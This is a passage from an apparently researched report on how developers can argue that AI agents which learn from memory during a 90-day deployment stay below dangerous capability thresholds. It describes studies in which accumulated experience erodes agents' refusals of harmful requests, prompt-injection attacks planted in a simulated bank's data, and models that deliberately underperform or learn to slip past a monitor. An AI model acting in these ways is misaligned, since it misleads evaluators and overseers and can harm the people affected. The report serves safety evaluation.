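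All of these methods assume that compressed experience produces the same learning as real-time experience. Manufacturers make a comparable assumption when they store drugs in warm conditions to speed up their decay. For a drug kept at 5°C, the accelerated test in ICH's draft normally runs at 25°C. This helps if warmth speeds up the same chemical reactions that occur at 5°C. ICH considers the standard method based on such tests unsuitable for biological drugs, partly because these drugs degrade in different ways.

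Littlewood and Strigini explain why engineers can rarely test software this way. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load, because load is a measurable stress and the bridge responds to it gradually. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, and engineers often have no single quantity they can increase to make every failure come sooner. An agent's number of tasks per day is at least measurable, but nobody has shown that doubling it makes the agent learn twice as fast.

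Results from a compressed test can be expected to differ from those of a real deployment, because some changes depend on how much time has passed and not on how much the agent has done. In the earlier example of an agent whose notes had a half-life of 30 days, memory lowered the success rate by 5 points at day 90. If the evaluator compressed the same work into 11 days and changed nothing else about the environment, only 11% of the notes would be out of date, and memory would raise the success rate by 23 points (own calculations). The compressed test would overestimate the agent's performance, which is a fairly safe error for an inability argument.

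A short test can also underestimate how much an agent will learn in deployment. An agent that sends a sales forecast may find out a month later whether it was right, but an 11-day test ends before that feedback arrives. A weekly memory review would happen once during the test and 12 times during the deployment. Evaluators can simulate these events, for example by showing the agent the month's sales immediately or running the review every few hours. But they have to know which events matter, and the agent then gets its feedback while the work is still fresh, which is not quite what happens in deployment.

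Evaluators can test the assumption over a short period by running copies of an agent at normal, double and quadruple speed and comparing their scores after the same number of active hours. If the scores agree, compression is harmless, at least over that range. If they don't, evaluators might be able to measure a conversion factor. ICH's draft uses one for water loss from certain containers. A manufacturer can measure the loss at 75% humidity and multiply it by three to get the loss at 25%, if the product loses water at a steady rate throughout the storage period. That factor has a physical basis, whereas a factor for learning would come from observing a few runs and might change as the agent got older.

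### Warm starts from real deployments

The fastest way to test how an agent performs after months of use is to load the memory and skill library of one already in use. If a company has an agent that has worked for 90 days, evaluators can copy its memory into a test system and measure its abilities the same day. They could also copy memories built up over 10, 30, 60 and 90 days of use and run each copy for three days, which would give scores across that range without a three-month wait.

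A warm start assumes that the copied memory contains everything the agent has gained. An agent may also depend on passwords, unfinished files, accounts with other services, or people who have learned to work with it. If the test system lacks these, the test will underestimate what the deployed agent can do. Evaluators can check for this by giving a test agent a copy of a running agent's memory and comparing the two agents' scores on the same tasks.

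It also assumes that the old deployment resembles the new one. An agent that has spent 90 days answering customers' questions probably has little in its notes about breaking into networks. The most useful memories for assessing the developer's claim would come from the agents that did security work and learned the most, rather than from an average selection. Operators may also have deleted the memories of agents that behaved strangely, which would remove the cases that evaluators most need to see.

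Comparing scores from memories of different ages can be misleading even when every copy is accurate. If the 90-day memory comes from a company that gives its agents better feedback than the company that supplied the 30-day memory, the difference in scores will look like growth. Using saved copies from the same agent at several ages avoids this problem. Ten tests from a single 30-day memory show how ten agents might continue from that point, but they don't represent ten independent 30-day-old agents because they all share the same first 30 days.

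Another difficulty is that an agent that is 90 days old today often began work with an older model. Loading its notes into the newest model shows how well the new model can use its predecessor's experience, which is useful if the developer plans such an upgrade. It doesn't show what the new model would have learned by doing the work itself. A stronger model might have written better notes or attempted tasks that the older one never tried, so the test could underestimate the new model's capability at day 90.

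A new kind of agent has no old memories before its first deployment. The developer could create artificial ones, for instance by asking a model to write the notes and programs an agent might have after three months. Testing the agent with these can reveal a danger early if it does well, but a bad result may mean that the invented notes are less useful than those a real agent would have written.

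## What can a safety argument claim from short runs?

Before the 90-day deployment starts, the developer has to write down a claim about it. The developer might use the same 72 hours of scores to claim that the agent will score about 50 on day 90, or that no copy of the agent will be able to break into a protected network before day 90. An inability argument requires the second claim, which needs much stronger evidence.

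### Inability arguments, 2024 to 2026

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the main types of safety argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, the robber doesn't steal. An inability argument is less reassuring if the agent learns during use, because it may gain abilities it lacked at first.

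This is partly why Clymer and colleagues require the system to stay incapable throughout the deployment window. In one of their examples, a model trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making steps that it didn't know before. They suggest that developers monitor capabilities after release or forecast them, and then demonstrate a margin of safety. However, the forecasting method they mention extrapolates from training compute, so it estimates what a larger model could do and doesn't cover the same model with three months of notes.

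A margin of safety is the gap between what the system can do and what it would have to do to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task and with its component steps, so that evaluators can see how far the system gets. They consider inability arguments potentially strong but expect them to stop working as AI improves, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

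Goemans and colleagues turned the idea into a template for safety arguments about cyberattacks. In their example, the system must not help a technical non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws. They say a test could underestimate the system if the evaluators don't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperforms. The template then assumes, without further evidence, that there are no other key sources of error. This leaves out learning during use, which may make an agent stronger by day 60 even if evaluators tested it perfectly on day 3. The template includes a protocol for revising the argument when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline. It also recommends conservative thresholds, so that some unexpected improvement doesn't immediately make the system dangerous.

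In its companion piece, AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. For at least one model, developers can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) had predicted that inability arguments would eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

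A developer using such a model needs a control argument instead. OpenAI monitors Astra for risky actions whenever it acts as an agent, including in training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports an overhead of about 20% of computation. But control arguments also assume limits on capability. The monitor must still detect risky actions by an agent that may have spent 90 days learning what the monitor misses, so the developer still needs to know how the agent's abilities change as it runs longer.

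### What current policies require after release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. It contains several provisions that bear on a long deployment:

- OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.
- It applies safety margins. In some cases it has treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.
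- It records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".
- It updates its risk report on a model if the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, new integrations or a serious incident.
- For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is needed. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.

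OpenAI says it included the first provision because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If an agent can improve its own notes and tools, that is another reason to treat an early test result as a lower bound.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. An earlier version of the policy allowed deployment under the company's existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not give a numerical margin.

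Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor the main text of Anthropic's version 3.4 mentions memory that an agent accumulates in use. Both companies mostly tie retesting to changes in the model; even with 90 days of notes, an agent still runs on the same model. OpenAI's broader wording about changed risks could cover such an agent, but only if someone measured the change. Scheduled reviews might not help either, because they are six months apart and a 90-day deployment could begin and end between them.

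These policies are still changing. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the Critical threshold. Under the 2025 version, a model at the lower "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The proposal concerns training, but it borrows from an older practice that suits a learning agent well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

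### Forecasting an average and excluding a danger

Suppose the developer forecasts a score of 50 for day 90, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the dangerous level is 60. The 95% interval runs from about 34 to 66, which includes the dangerous level. The score will probably be below 60, since the chance of a higher score is only about 11% if the errors follow a normal distribution (own calculation), but that is not enough to support a safety claim.

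With 100 deployed copies, the developer should expect about 11 to be above the dangerous level, but the risk depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the copies learn at different speeds, some of the 100 will almost certainly be dangerous. If the copies are all alike and the developer is unsure about the formula, there is an 11% chance that all 100 are dangerous and an 89% chance that none is.

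The table shows how high the dangerous level would have to be for the developer to be 95% confident that no copy reaches it, assuming that the copies differ independently (own calculations).

| Deployed copies | Lowest dangerous level the forecast can exclude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 100 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 85 |

The central forecast is 50 in every row. A more precise estimate of the average wouldn't change the table, because the fastest learners determine the result. The table also relies on the normal distribution far from its centre, where a few dozen test runs provide almost no data.

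An average over tasks hides differences, just as an average over copies does. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, let agents learn from ordinary tasks in a simulated bank and then planted malicious instructions in the data the agents read. With one learning method, the agents completed 84% of ordinary tasks correctly, up from 74%. The attackers' average success rate across nine kinds of attack rose by only 3.4 percentage points, but the changes for individual kinds ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 17. The share of attacked runs with unauthorised changes to accounts also rose, from 58% to 69%.

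Li and Zhu repeated the whole learning process three times. The attackers' success rate rose in two repetitions and fell by 7.4 points in the third. The experiment measured how easily others could misuse the agents, not the agents' own skill at intrusion. Three repetitions are also too few to show how extreme the worst copy might be. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the average would have missed the large rise on one kind of attack.

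### Refusals that look like inability

An agent can fail a dangerous task because it can't do it or because it refuses to try. If accumulated experience makes the agent more willing, its score can jump without any new skill.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software faults for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. When given those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, a fall of 45 percentage points.

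The agent's success rate on the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. After learning, it succeeded on about 45% of the requests it didn't refuse (own calculation). An evaluator who saw only the first success rate might have concluded that the agent could barely write harmful code, when it had refused nearly every time.

This is a before-and-after comparison of one agent, but a broader study found the same tendency. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents on seven models and gave them experience from harmless tasks only. When tested with a fixed store of this experience, all seven carried out more harmful requests than before. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23% on a test of web-browsing agents.

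To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. On the web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that five models carried out rose by 5 to 16 percentage points with experience, and by at most 3 with the extra instructions. The researchers argue that the stored experience, which consists of ways to get things done, pushes agents to act where they would otherwise decline.

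A rise in dangerous scores can reflect greater ability as well as greater willingness. The researchers examined responses that had changed from safe to unsafe. In up to 39% of them, depending on the model and the test, the experience had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, so its earlier failures had been technical.

When agents kept learning during the test, most of the decline in safety came early and persisted, so a short run in which agents accumulate experience might reveal it. But safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. When the agents' memory included refusals of harmful tasks, however, they behaved more safely but also refused some harmless requests, which could make them appear less capable than they are.

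For the developer, this is a problem with the first of the five premises, that the measurements reflect capability. Extra training on the test tasks, which Clymer and colleagues already require, should remove most refusals. Evaluators should also count refusals separately from failed attempts and repeat the count as the agent ages. At the refusal rates Shao and colleagues measured, an agent that can complete 40% of the intrusion tasks it attempts would score 0.2% before learning and 18% afterwards, even though its skill had not changed (own calculation).

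### The case for extrapolating

A developer can make a serious case for extending the curve beyond the test. On average, agents gain less from each extra hour, and measured curves often flatten before the test ends. Going from 72 hours to 90 days takes only about five doublings of run time. The developer can also leave a margin large enough to cover the remaining error.

A short run can show how much an agent's progress would have to speed up for it to become dangerous during deployment. Suppose the agent scores 30 at hour 72, gained one point between hours 36 and 72, and becomes dangerous at 60. If it gains one point each time its running time doubles, it will score about 35 on day 90. To reach 60 by then, it would have to gain an average of 6.1 points per doubling, about six times its latest rate (own calculations). The safety argument holds if the average gain stays below that, so the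 developer doesn't need to know the ceiling or choose between S-curves.

Diminishing returns support the second premise, the choice of formula. But this support comes mainly from averages over many tasks, while the developer's claim is about one skill. A single skill may appear late if it depends on a chain of others.

The five doublings help with the third premise, because errors in the fitted parameters grow less over a short distance. However, the distance is short only if growth follows log time. Many events that could violate the last two premises, such as a memory review or a scheduled model upgrade, happen on a calendar schedule.

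Flat scores on the third day also support the third premise, because they help locate the ceiling of the current curve. They provide little evidence for the fourth premise, that the same process will continue, because a sharp enough break would be almost undetectable in earlier scores.

The margin is the most useful of the four points because the conclusion still holds if an error in any of the premises is smaller than the margin. But a margin of 30 percentage points may not be enough. On one of the humanoid robot tasks described earlier, the success rate rose by 32 percentage points in one doubling of practice, after two doublings without progress. A score of zero on an all-or-nothing task doesn't establish a margin, since the agent may be only one step short of success.

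A wide enough margin can still be convincing. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Few people would expect three months of notes to let it break into a protected network. That confidence hardly depends on a growth curve, because it comes from knowing how little the model can do even with good instructions. The developer could look for similar evidence by giving the agent the best notes and programs security experts can write. If it still fails even the easier versions of the task, its own notes are less likely to make it dangerous.

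### The case against, and its weaknesses

Critics can answer that the inference needs all five premises and that the developer can't check the last two from early scores. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts for agents at an extrapolation ratio of 30. A forecast that is too low could also do more harm than one that is too high, because it could allow a serious attack rather than just delay a useful product.

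This is a good argument against a firm bound for 90 days, but it has weaknesses. A late break is always conceivable, but so is a user discovering a dangerous way to use a model months after its release. OpenAI accepts that its tests give only a lower bound but still deploys models, with margins, safeguards and monitoring.

There is also little evidence that agents start to improve faster later on, since none of the studies of growing skill libraries found this. Outdated notes could just as well make an agent worse over three months.

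Strict demands can also have side effects. A developer that must finish a 90-day pilot before every 90-day deployment may keep using an older model with weaker safeguards, or deploy the new one without any formal safety argument. The critics' objections are much weaker against a claim about the next week than against one about the next three months.

### Four claims and the support they need

The table grades four claims that the developer might make after a set of 72-hour runs.

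| Claim | Support it needs | Can 72-hour runs provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average score on day 90 will be about 50 | A formula that has passed forecasting tests, a range across rival formulas, and a stated assumption that no break occurs | Partly. The result is a conditional forecast, with no record yet at this ratio |
| No copy will reach the dangerous level in its first 72 hours | Realistic tasks, thorough testing without refusals, many independent runs, and a margin for the best copy | Yes, with enough runs |
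| No copy will reach it within 90 days | All five premises, for the specific skill and the fastest-learning copy, plus evidence about late breaks | No. It also needs tests of older agents or strong evidence that the skill is out of reach |
| No copy will reach it before the next retest, and the developer will stop any that comes close | A limit on growth between tests, tests of the deployed agents' own memories, and a reliable way to stop them | For a short first interval. Later intervals need new tests |

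The second claim is demanding even though it involves no extrapolation in time. If none of 59 independent runs reaches the dangerous level, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of copies would do so in 72 hours. But with 59 tested and 100 deployed copies, there is a 63% chance that the best performer is a deployed one (own calculations). The developer therefore needs the highest test score to be below the dangerous level by some margin.

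The fourth claim replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones. If the developer extrapolates to at most twice the tested duration, a limit that drug regulators have used, the 72-hour test covers the agent up to day 6. Retests on days 6, 12, 24 and 48 would then cover the full 90 days. With a limit of 1.5 times, the developer would need eight retests instead of four (own calculations).

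This kind of schedule suits growth that slows in log time, but it leaves the agents untested for the last 42 days. A break on day 49 could go unnoticed until the end of the deployment. Weekly retests would limit that delay to a week, so they are better if the developer is more worried about breaks than about steady growth.

### Resets, age limits, expiry dates and retest triggers

The developer can also shorten the extrapolation by limiting how long an agent accumulates experience. If the test lasts 72 hours and an operator wipes the agent's memory every 72 hours, no deployed agent accumulates experience for longer than the tested agents did, and the extrapolation ratio is 1.

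The obvious drawback is lost performance. Resetting the agent every three days would interrupt fewer tasks than restarting it every two hours did in *EdgeBench*, but it would still delete lessons that customers are paying for.

Resets also turn one long run into many short ones. With 100 copies, a 90-day deployment would contain 3,000 fresh 72-hour runs. If each run has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one is 95%. To reduce that to 5%, the chance per run would have to be about 0.002%. Showing this from incident counts alone would take about 175,000 test runs without an incident (own calculations), so the developer would have to rely on a wide margin in the scores instead.

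A reset may not erase everything the agent has learned. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, traces how stored information moves into other forms. A note may become a rule in a workflow, a tool that other agents use or a document in a shared folder. If the operator deletes only the original note, these later versions can still influence the agent. Stored information that has had no effect for weeks can affect behavior again when an agent retrieves it. In the intrusion example, passwords and access that the agent has already obtained would also survive a memory wipe.

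Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs reach such descendants, or on how agents behave once they start learning again. The developer should therefore compare a reset agent with a new one on the same tasks, including how often each refuses. If the reset agent scores higher, some of its experience has probably survived. The test should run long enough for the agent to search shared files and resume learning, because a check right after the reset could miss the difference.

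A maximum age limits how much an agent accumulates without requiring frequent wipes. For instance, the developer could retire each agent on day 30 and extend the limit as older pilot agents pass their tests. This preserves more of the benefit than frequent wipes do, but requires a month of testing first. If the old agent writes handover notes and its replacement reads them, the replacement inherits part of the old agent's experience, and the developer can no longer treat its age as zero.

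An expiry date applies to the safety argument, not to the agent, so it protects nobody if the agent keeps running after the argument lapses. A reader's comment on *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* quotes a claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". The reader asks whether the developer would then withdraw or update the system, or whether the limit just makes the risk easier to assess. The expiry date should also be set in units of experience, such as active hours. With a ratio of 2, a 72-hour test covers 144 active hours, which an agent working around the clock reaches in six days and one working 20 hours a week reaches in about seven weeks (own calculation). Renewing the argument takes time and money, and a company with paying customers may be inclined to approve renewals automatically.

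Some changes don't follow a schedule, so the developer should also retest whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission, imports memory from another agent, refuses less often, or suddenly reuses old skills more often. The developer can also set an alarm below the dangerous level. If that level is 60, the agent might gain eight points between tests, and the measurement error is five points, the alarm should sound at 47 (own calculation).

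Frequent tests produce false alarms. Retesting 100 copies of an agent weekly for 12 weeks takes 1,200 tests, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would stop about 12 harmless agents (own calculation). If the developer raises the alarm threshold in response, it will have less time to act on a real warning.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators revoke a system's certification immediately if new evidence invalidates its safety case. They also suggest that independent experts prepare a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers don't hear only from the developer. But Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur faster than monitoring can detect it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. If the model's weights are public, the developer also can't recall the copies that other people are running.
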